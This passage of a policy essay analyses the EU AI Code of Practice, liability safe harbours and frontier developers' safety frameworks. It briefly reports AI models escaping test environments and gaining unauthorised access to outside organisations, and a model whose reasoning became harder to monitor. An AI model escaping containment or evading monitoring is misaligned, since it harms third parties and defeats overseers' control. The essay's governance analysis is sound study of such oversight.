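The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. General validity might have made following the Code the only accepted way to comply. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission instead assesses whether a code covers the legal obligations, publishes its assessment, and regularly monitors whether the code is achieving its objectives.

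That assessment could help keep the Code current. In guidance on a separate code for labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission says that following a code without a positive assessment does not have the same legal value. If the Commission were willing to withdraw its approval of an outdated code, signatories would have a strong reason to agree to a revision. Developers can fairly complain that this gives them less certainty than a harmonised standard would. But a presumption would give the most certainty about dangers the drafters had already thought of, and for a new technology I think it is worth giving up some of that certainty so that the regulator can act on the dangers they missed.

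### Ohio's moving safe harbour

Ohio gives firms a stronger reward but requires them to keep up with revisions. Its Data Protection Act, in effect since November 2018, covers businesses that hold personal information. Victims of a data breach may sue a business in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence, for failing to take reasonable security measures. The business has a complete defence to that claim if it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework.

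The statute lists the frameworks, which include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-171, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. A firm that handles payment cards can use PCI DSS together with one of the others. When the publisher of a framework issues a final revision, a business relying on that framework has one year to conform. NIST published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework on 26 February 2024, so businesses using version 1.1 had until 26 February 2025 to conform to the new version.

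The one-year limit would have prevented a freeze like the one the Pentagon imposed on SP 800-171. Since May 2025, an Ohio defence contractor that relies on SP 800-171 has had to follow Revision 3 to keep its legal defence in a lawsuit, but its federal contract still requires Revision 2.

Still, the safe harbour's requirements change only when a publisher revises its framework. A business can choose its framework and may prefer one that is seldom revised. The main standard in the ISO/IEC 27000 family went nine years between its 2013 and 2022 editions. A drafter could address this by providing for any framework to be removed from the list if its publisher hasn't reviewed it for, say, three years.

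The one-year rule also leaves the defence itself unchanged. Because the defence is complete, a business that already conforms saves nothing in tort damages by doing more, so in theory it will wait for the next edition. But the defence doesn't cover claims for breach of contract, and the business has to prove that it conformed. That can be hard with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which describes outcomes and has no pass mark. The law's requirements also vary with the size of the business, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

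Few published rulings address the defence, partly because a defence that depends on detailed facts is difficult to win early in a case, and most data-breach lawsuits settle before trial. We also do not know whether Ohio businesses improved their security because of the law. Its main effect may have been to give security staff an argument for funding, which would be useful even if no court ever applied the defence.

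Other states have copied the idea with smaller rewards. Connecticut's 2021 law protects conforming businesses only from punitive damages, which courts add to punish bad conduct, so victims can still recover their losses. This version is better for avoiding a ceiling, because a business still saves money with each breach it prevents.

### Protection for certified AI developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar exchange for AI. A government commission would license several private bodies to write their own safety and security standards and audit developers against them once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that earned a certificate would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

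A developer would lose the immunity if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would also stay liable for their own use of a model, so a company whose model escaped during testing and defrauded people could still face a lawsuit.

Ball argues that AI, like electricity or the telephone, will become a foundation for most other activity, and that we don't let victims of telephone fraud sue the phone company. Intelligence can contribute to almost any harm, so it is hard to say which misuses a developer could not have foreseen. If lawsuits come first, judges and juries with no expertise in AI will write the first real safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrive. This last concern is reasonable, although *The T.J. Hooper* is a decent counterexample, since judges who were not sailors reached a sensible answer about radios.

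One objection is that certified developers will do no more than the certificate requires. Ball's main reply is that the private bodies would demand a heightened standard of care and could revise their methods faster than a government agency. In the two-firm example, the heightened standard means setting the certificate at 8 instead of 6, so the leader doesn't cut back even with full immunity. If the laggard also joins, expected harm falls to 24, lower than under any other arrangement.

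But the private bodies would compete for customers. If a second body offered the same immunity for a level of 6, each firm could cut its costs from 32 to 18 by switching. New Zealand's private building certifiers had a similar incentive to lower their standards.

Ball anticipates this race to the bottom. If a body's negligence were discovered, perhaps because one of its customers' models had caused major harm, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Each developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body with careless customers.

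In the example, losing protection would cost the leader 32 in damages at a level of 6, so saving 14 is worth the risk unless the chance of revocation is above 14/32, or about 44%. The laggard would lose only 16, so deterring it would take a chance of about 88%. Those chances are high for a penalty that may not be imposed until after a disaster. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to use it if most of the industry had the same certifier. The commission would do better to set a minimum that every private body must require and to test some certified models itself.

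Ball also suggests weaker forms of protection, in which immunity could cover only incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, developers would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Suppose a safeguard would halve both a 10% chance of a $100 million incident and a 1% chance of a $2 billion one. Without immunity, it would save the developer $5 million in expected damages on the first and $10 million on the second. Full immunity removes both savings, but immunity with a threshold preserves the larger one, which should matter most in a law aimed at catastrophes. The developer has to be able to pay, though, so the law would also need to require insurance or a minimum level of capital.

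Another variant would replace immunity with a presumption against liability that victims could rebut. Texas has such a rule for ordinary products that meet federal safety standards. Victims can overcome the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the regulator. Applied to AI, the second condition would give developers a strong reason to report dangerous abilities that they knew about but the certifier's tests had missed.

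Legislators have taken up parts of the idea. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate private certifying bodies, and an early version gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, supported the bill, but it stalled in a Senate committee that year. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offered developers protection from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers published technical documentation and kept it up to date. For this protection, the bill required disclosure but not certification, so a developer could have qualified by accurately describing weak safeguards.

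Ball concedes that some developers might decline to take part if the protection were softer. But he expects corporate customers to care so much about a developer's reputation that a certificate could matter far more to the industry than an ordinary government fine. If he is right, the certificate is a valuable fixed reward by itself, and legislators could first try offering it without immunity.

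## Applying a state-of-the-art duty to frontier AI: the EU Code of Practice

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice gets lighter paperwork for following it, so it matters how much the Code demands and whether those demands increase as models advance. The Code relies mainly on a state-of-the-art duty. AI developers working out what this duty means can't draw on decades of security practice, as a hospital with a similar duty can. The few companies that build the most capable models also do much of the research on making them safe.

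### What Articles 55 and 56 require

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale across the EU. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
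- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Only the duty to evaluate mentions the state of the art. The Act doesn't specify how good a risk assessment or a safeguard must be, so most of the demanding language comes from the Code.

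The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, did not change Article 55, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* confirms. It changed how the Commission assesses and monitors codes of practice under *Article 56*, but two older provisions of that article matter more for keeping a code current. The AI Office must encourage and facilitate the review of codes "as appropriate", with no deadline. If it finds a code inadequate, the Commission may impose common rules instead, which gives developers a reason to accept a stricter edition while they still have a say in it.

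The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with Article 55. The experts who led its drafting said in an accompanying statement that they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

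### The Code's three levels of practice

The chapter's glossary defines three terms for how good a practice has to be. The last column gives an invented example about testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Term | Meaning in the Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | What developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate the risk at the time | A set of difficult questions written by biologists |
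| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | A newly published method that retrains the model to stop refusing, then measures how much it helps novices in a laboratory |
| Appropriate | Whatever is suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether best practice, state of the art or something beyond both | Whichever test can settle whether the risk is acceptable |

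The Code's "best practice" resembles the lowest level in the German hierarchy, the generally accepted rules, except that only developers' acceptance counts. The Code's "state of the art" is more demanding than the German standard of the same name because it includes the forefront of research. It is therefore close to the "state of science and technology", the standard the German parliament chose for nuclear reactors.

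The chapter's introduction says that even "appropriate", which looks like the loosest of the three terms, will often mean at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer may be able to stop at the biologists' questions if its model is small and fails all of them, but probably not if the model answers most of them correctly.

The Code applies these terms unevenly:

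| Part of the developer's work | Required level |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | At least state of the art |
| Evaluations, including the effort to draw out everything the model can do | At least state of the art |
| Risk modelling, which traces the ways harm could come about | At least state of the art |
| Estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be | At least state of the art |
| Tests of whether safeguards work | At least state-of-the-art techniques |
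| The safeguards themselves, such as filters on a model's answers | Appropriate |
| Protection against theft | Listed measures, or alternatives that meet the same objectives |

The Code is therefore stricter about measuring danger than about reducing it. This makes some sense, because a developer may proceed with a model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable, and good measurements make ineffective safeguards harder to overlook. The main weakness is that the developer decides what "acceptable" means.

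### How the duty can rise without a new edition

A developer must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. METR's measure of task length grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four months. A yearly check would be too slow on its own, so the Code also requires an earlier one if the developer has reasonable grounds to think its framework no longer works. A serious incident or near miss can provide those grounds, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

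The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework and how the developer expects to build and use its models over the next 12 months. The developer must then update the framework where necessary and record what changed and why. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office a new report at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed or are about to be replaced.

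The Code has a sensible answer to the problem of the top tier. It names four risks that every developer must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each of these, the developer has to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. Suppose a developer's highest tier for cyberattacks covers models that can exploit flaws in common software, and its new model reaches it. The developer has to add another tier, perhaps for models that can break into a well-defended network unaided. It must describe the safeguards that tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached.

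A developer can still put the next tier a long way off. If that tier starts at models that could shut down a continent's power grid, several generations of models might improve without triggering any new safeguards. The developer must justify its tiers to the AI Office, but it doesn't need outside approval for them in advance.

The Code's security rules pair each listed measure with an objective, and a developer that departs from the list must use an alternative that achieves the same objective. For example, the Code lists multi-factor authentication as a way to prevent unauthorised access to the network, so a developer that relies on easily captured text-message codes has installed the listed measure without meeting its objective. Under the glossary, a list introduced by "including" is a minimum, so following it may not be enough to meet the duty.

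Businesses that handle payment cards must convince an independent assessor before relying on an alternative control, but an AI developer only has to explain its choice in its report to the AI Office. Any effective challenge therefore has to come from the office's staff.

Developers must also record why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, and show the AI Office this record on request. The record would be more useful if developers also had to name the strongest method they rejected. A developer can nearly always say something good about the test it chose, but explaining why it passed over a better one is harder.

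### Relief for "similarly safe or safer" models

Repeating every test for every small variant of a model would waste effort, so the Code lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model". If the new model is similarly safe or safer for a given risk, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent evaluations of that risk or give outside researchers free access to look for it after release. If the same is true for every risk, some reporting duties no longer apply either.

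To qualify, the new model must present no materially different scenario for harm. Its scores on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer must also allow a safety margin for errors in the comparison.

These conditions are fairly strict, but they have a gap. The Code lets a developer disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk, and it doesn't clearly prevent a model that qualified this way from becoming the reference for the next one. Suppose a developer treats a 3% higher score as minor. After ten such steps, the latest model would score 34% higher than the last one that outsiders tested, even though each comparison showed only a minor increase. A drafter could close the gap by requiring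 developers to compare every new model with one that independent evaluators have examined.

Models that were on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment. This matters little at the frontier, because few leading models in December 2026 could pass as no more capable than one from before July 2025. Over the 17 months between those dates, the length of task that models can handle would have grown by a factor of 5 at the slower of METR's two rates and 19 at the faster.

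If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. That seems too long, because the newer model could well be unsafe for the same reason.

### When a free model cancels the security rules

The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could get for free. But it also means the duty to protect a model can end without any decision by the developer or the regulator.

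How soon the security commitment ends depends on how far downloadable models trail the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate a lag of about three months. Suppose a developer finishes training a leading model on 1 January, tests it for two months and sells it for a year from 1 March. A downloadable model catches up around 1 June and soon overtakes it. The commitment covers the developer's model for about five months, including the two before release, but not for its remaining nine months on sale.

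| Lag of downloadable models | Share of the year on sale covered |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% |
| 3 months | 25% |
| 6 months | 50% |

A developer that releases models four months behind the leaders would be exempt for every model from the day of its release. The difference in ability may be small. On METR's measure, a model three months behind the leader can handle tasks about 74% as long if the length of tasks that leading models can handle doubles every seven months, and about 59% as long if it doubles every four.

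The Code also doesn't say how to compare capabilities for this exemption. A closed model might have a lower average score than a downloadable one and still be much better at designing pathogens. The rule on similarly safe models avoids this problem because it applies to each risk separately, and the drafters could have used the same wording here.

The exemption also covers too many kinds of protection. The security commitment includes both measures against theft and "sandboxes", which are sealed environments that stop a model from copying itself elsewhere or reaching outside systems. A downloadable rival makes a stolen model less valuable, but it doesn't reduce the harm a model could do by escaping and attacking someone else's network. It would make more sense to limit the exemption to measures that only prevent theft.

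The Code's exemption means that one company that publishes a powerful model can lower the requirement for every developer with a weaker one, even if the publisher never signed the Code, whereas under the approach based on the best performers, the leading firm's safest practice can raise the requirement for everyone. Article 55's duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity has no such exemption, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still act against a developer that left a dangerous model unprotected.

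### The Oxford proposal for deciding what counts

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies who determines the state of the art or how to settle disagreements about it. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to determine it. Its 17 authors come from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the think tank The Future Society and other organisations. They discussed an early version at an October 2025 workshop with experts on AI and on other high-risk fields.

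Their main argument follows from the glossary. If best practice is what developers accept, the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice, can't also depend on developers' acceptance. Eder and colleagues would therefore let the wider community of experts establish the state of the art through peer review, independent reproduction of results or structured surveys of expert opinion. A university or a non-profit could then raise the requirement for every developer.

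They propose three criteria, drawn from precedents in EU law. A measure must be available, meaning developers can feasibly adopt it. It must be proportionate, with a good balance between effectiveness and burden. And outsiders must be able to verify the claims made for it.

Suppose a university publishes the method that retrains a model before testing it. Developers can run it on their own models, so it is available. It finds dangerous abilities that the ordinary questions miss and costs €200,000 per model, which is probably proportionate for a risk of mass casualties. A second laboratory replicates the result. The AI Office could then declare the method state of the art, and developers would have to use it or something better. A developer that claimed its own secret test was better would have to disclose enough for someone else to check.

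The memo sets out a process in three steps: monitoring for gaps, letting anyone submit evidence of a better method, and assessment by the AI Office with help from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Future Society (2026) lists five recommendations for putting this into practice:

1. Publish guidance on how to judge a measure's effectiveness.
2. Create secure channels for submitting and sharing evidence.
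3. Give the Scientific Panel a formal role in disputed or high-impact cases.
4. Collect regular advice from researchers, government AI institutes and networks of evaluators.
5. Keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

Eder and colleagues thus offer a procedure. They don't determine which tests or safeguards already qualify, or which risks lack an adequate method. Filling the register would be hard because evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world remains limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). TeleTrusT could ask security experts whether a measure had proved itself in practice, but many AI safeguards haven't been in use long enough for anyone to say. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a research agenda with many contributors, was written to show where the field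 still needs progress before it can reach a robust consensus.

The availability criterion would make the Code somewhat less demanding than its glossary suggests, by excluding ideas that nobody can yet put into practice. The proportionality criterion is more debatable because, like the Swiss definition of the state of the art, it makes cost part of the test. A developer could therefore dismiss an expensive method without having to justify not using it. Eder and colleagues partly address this by accepting more demanding measures, even at greater cost, where risks are high or uncertain.

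A register could also become a ceiling if auditors treat it as complete, as can happen with TeleTrusT's guideline. But a register would weaken the ratchet effect, because a developer that hides a good safeguard gains less if a university can publish a similar one and have it added.

### Developers setting their own yardstick

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over. The Code names the stages at which developers must disclose something, but largely leaves developers to decide what is relevant and how much justification is enough. Better science wouldn't fully solve this, because some of the choices are about values.

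Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused dangerous requests during tests of its abilities. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have helped if it had been willing. This choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and make its model look much safer. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70% under OpenAI's method and 30% under the other, so a tier that starts at 50% would apply only under OpenAI's method.

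OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because the company regarded its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. An outside evaluator can check how well monitoring works, but deciding whether reduced monitoring is acceptable requires a judgement about risk. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which such judgements arise. Developers would have to explain their decision at each point, but the office would not prescribe what to decide. This would at least let the office see when one company's choices differ sharply from its competitors'.

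*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) makes the more practical complaint that the Code requires risk tiers and thresholds but gives too little guidance on turning them into a working system. In the Code's defence, the think tank interface explains that the Act uses broad terms because specific rules could become obsolete before anyone implemented them. European standards bodies would normally fill in the details, but that can take years, and the drafters had to finish the Code in less than a year.

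The Code also takes some choices away from developers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that no company's framework at the time comprehensively covered all four named risks. For example, Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. When testing a model, developers must try at least as hard to draw out its abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must normally bring in independent evaluators, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

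The criticism is therefore stronger for some parts of the Code than for others. Developers have much less freedom over testing than before, but they still largely decide where to put the tiers and how much risk to accept, and those decisions determine whether a test result has any consequences.

### The charge of overreach

Some industry groups saw "serious issues" in the Code's March 2025 draft, including "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta refused to sign the final version, citing its possible effect on AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Most other leading Western developers signed. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

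The complaint has some basis in the text. Article 55 applies the state-of-the-art duty to evaluations, while the Code extends it to the safety framework, risk modelling and risk estimates. But Article 55 also requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it is hard to see how they could do that properly with outdated methods. The Code is also voluntary, and a company that dislikes it can propose another adequate way to comply.

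The final version also eases the burden of external evaluation. A developer can go without independent evaluators if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Smaller companies may seek help from the AI Office and submit less detailed reports. The charge would become more convincing if the Commission left the computing threshold unchanged, because rules written for 5 to 15 companies would then apply to many developers far behind the frontier.

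### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures. It can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says it now expects companies to have prepared. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 developers received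 requests, although the Commission hasn't published a full list.

Two incidents from the summer soon became the main test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had asked the two companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of models. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*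 (2026), citing Euronews.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On that reading, an escape during an internal test falls outside the rules, however much damage it does. Lawyers who disagree can point to Article 55, which covers risks from a model's "development", and to the Code, which applies throughout a model's life, including before its release.

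These arguments are consistent if the duties cover the development of any model that the company eventually sells. Models it never sells would remain outside the duties, which would be awkward because a developer could avoid the rules by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use. Even if a state-of-the-art duty rises as fast as the technology, it can fail to address the risk if it starts to apply too late.

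As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has so far only asked questions about fairly basic matters, and has not issued fines or ordered changes to a model. Data protection regulators mostly fined companies for missing standard precautions, and the AI Office may likewise start by enforcing something closer to best practice. That is fine in the first few months, but developers can't yet learn from it what the forefront requires of them.

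### Staff and the next edition

Deciding whether a method is at the forefront requires people who could plausibly have invented it. In July 2025 the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They wanted faster recruitment and much higher pay for technical experts, as at the UK's AI Security Institute. They also warned that nobody at the office was responsible for tracking frontier AI development and considering what it meant for the office's work.

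The 2026 amendments require the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but leave the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had also recommended.

The number of staff needed to examine reports depends on how many models the rules cover. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and examining the report on each model takes five people a month. The 40 reports need 200 person-months, or about 17 full-time staff. If an outdated threshold raised the number of covered models to 400 a year, examining their reports would take about 167 staff, leaving few people to investigate incidents or run tests.

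The chairs also proposed reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The compliance-software company Dastra says the Code will be reviewed at least every two years, but Article 56 doesn't set that deadline. The first edition took about nine months to draft, so a two-year cycle would match the slowest review timetable compared earlier, in which task length grew at least 26-fold before the next revision.

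The terms "state of the art" and "appropriate" can keep up with some of that growth, but the Code's fixed details can't. For example, the Code requires every developer to guard against outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. As AI agents get better at hacking, the same €1 million buys a much more capable attack. The description is only a minimum, because developers must also consider any other attackers they expect. But preparing for stronger attackers is more expensive, and few developers will do it unless the AI Office updates the description between editions.

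## Relying on developers' own frameworks: company thresholds and US state laws

The EU's Code of Practice makes each developer write a safety framework and set its own risk tiers. Companies were doing this before any law required it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and Google DeepMind became the third developer to adopt one in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 policies provide for updates, but only eight describe conditions for halting development.

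California has since required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Neither state sets the level of safety the framework must reach, so the companies' own texts matter a great deal.

### From a test result to a safeguard

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. The developer tests each new model, decides whether it has reached the threshold and, if it has, applies the safeguards listed for it, much as a laboratory moves to a higher biosafety level. The three best-known frameworks do this in different ways:

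| Developer | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four thresholds, covering two kinds of weapons work, sabotage by AI systems and automated research | Safeguards the company plans to apply, alongside stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry |
| OpenAI | "High" or "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release, and at the critical level during development too |
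| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels", with lower "tracked" levels since April 2026 | A documented safety case, which an internal body must approve before wide release |

A model reaches the lower weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Suppose 10% of volunteers with such degrees can plan a difficult laboratory procedure unaided, and 40% can with the model's help. Anthropic has to decide whether that increase counts as significant help, because the policy sets no pass mark.

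If Anthropic decides that it does, the model needs classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. The company also checks users who ask for exemptions, protects the model against theft and pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. It then has to test whether these safeguards work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for attacking the company's own classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with bug bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and concluded in October that it had met the goal of at least matching their results.

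Early editions of Anthropic's policy specified its tests in advance. In 2024 the company instead required itself to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests may miss new risks and that its most accurate tests change often. These are the usual arguments for a goal-based rule, but here the company sets the goal, chooses the test and judges the result.

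### How the frameworks changed in 2025 and 2026

Developers revised their frameworks often, and usually tightened some parts while loosening others:

| Revision | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | A threshold for helping moderately resourced states build weapons | A promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stronger requirements for reducing risk, and coverage of misaligned models used inside the company | Tracking of persuasion as a severe risk |
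| Anthropic, May 2025 | Nothing obvious | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A level for harmful manipulation, more detail on assessing risk | Nothing obvious |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, a public roadmap, outside review in some cases | The commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever rivals do |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Tracked levels, a higher security standard, a section on governance | Nothing obvious |
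| Anthropic, April 2026 | Power for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews | Nothing obvious |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A duty to disclose that it has redacted a risk report | A narrower research threshold, and full reports for at least 200 staff instead of everyone with regular clearance |

Some changes to developers' frameworks are less serious than they sound. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate precautions, although it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while "high" in the new framework describes what the model can do before them. A dangerous model with excellent safeguards could therefore pass under either version.

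Dropping persuasion was a clearer loosening. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. Thirteen months later, its *Frontier Governance Framework* included risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote this second document to show how it meets California's law and the EU Code. The Code requires every signatory to consider manipulation as a risk, so an outside requirement restored a subject that OpenAI had removed from its own list.

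Anthropic's change of February 2026 was the most important. The company had promised to hold its own models to an acceptable level of risk regardless of what competitors did. It now separates what it expects to achieve alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It calls the goals in its roadmap public goals, not "hard commitments". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

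The explanation makes sense, since a company that publishes an impossible promise will eventually break it. But the old commitment protected the public most when competition made it hard to keep. Critics make related complaints about the other frameworks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but "totally inadequate", partly because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels and the new security standard, but finds the governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

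### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

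The argument for such a clause is that a safeguard prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose one careless developer's model causes expected harm of 100. A second developer's model adds only 10 without safeguards, because most people who would misuse it already use the first. Safeguards would reduce that 10 to 1. The second developer can truthfully say that dropping its safeguards raises total expected harm by less than a tenth, from 101 to 110.

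But if four developers reason this way, the total reaches 140 instead of 104. Each developer's added harm looks small only because that developer treats the others' behaviour as fixed. The added harm could also be much more than 10 if the later model is better at the dangerous task than the one criminals already have. These clauses let the least careful developer lower the requirement for all the others, as a downloadable model can under the EU Code's security rules.

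Anthropic now handles rivals through three commitments. The first two apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if it has to |
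| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The third commitment is a weak version of Japan's Top Runner programme, with a leader to follow but no target year. The table also leaves out what seems the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the table doesn't cover. If it goes ahead mainly because its own contribution to the risk is small, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. If it also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish its comparison with competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. OpenAI's condition of public acknowledgement serves a similar purpose, since a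 company that has to announce a relaxation will probably think harder about it.

Google DeepMind is less specific. It acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI research

AI systems that speed up AI research could bring every other danger forward, so Anthropic has a threshold for this too. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it meets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Second, it must be plausible that automated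 research accounts for much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year would bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

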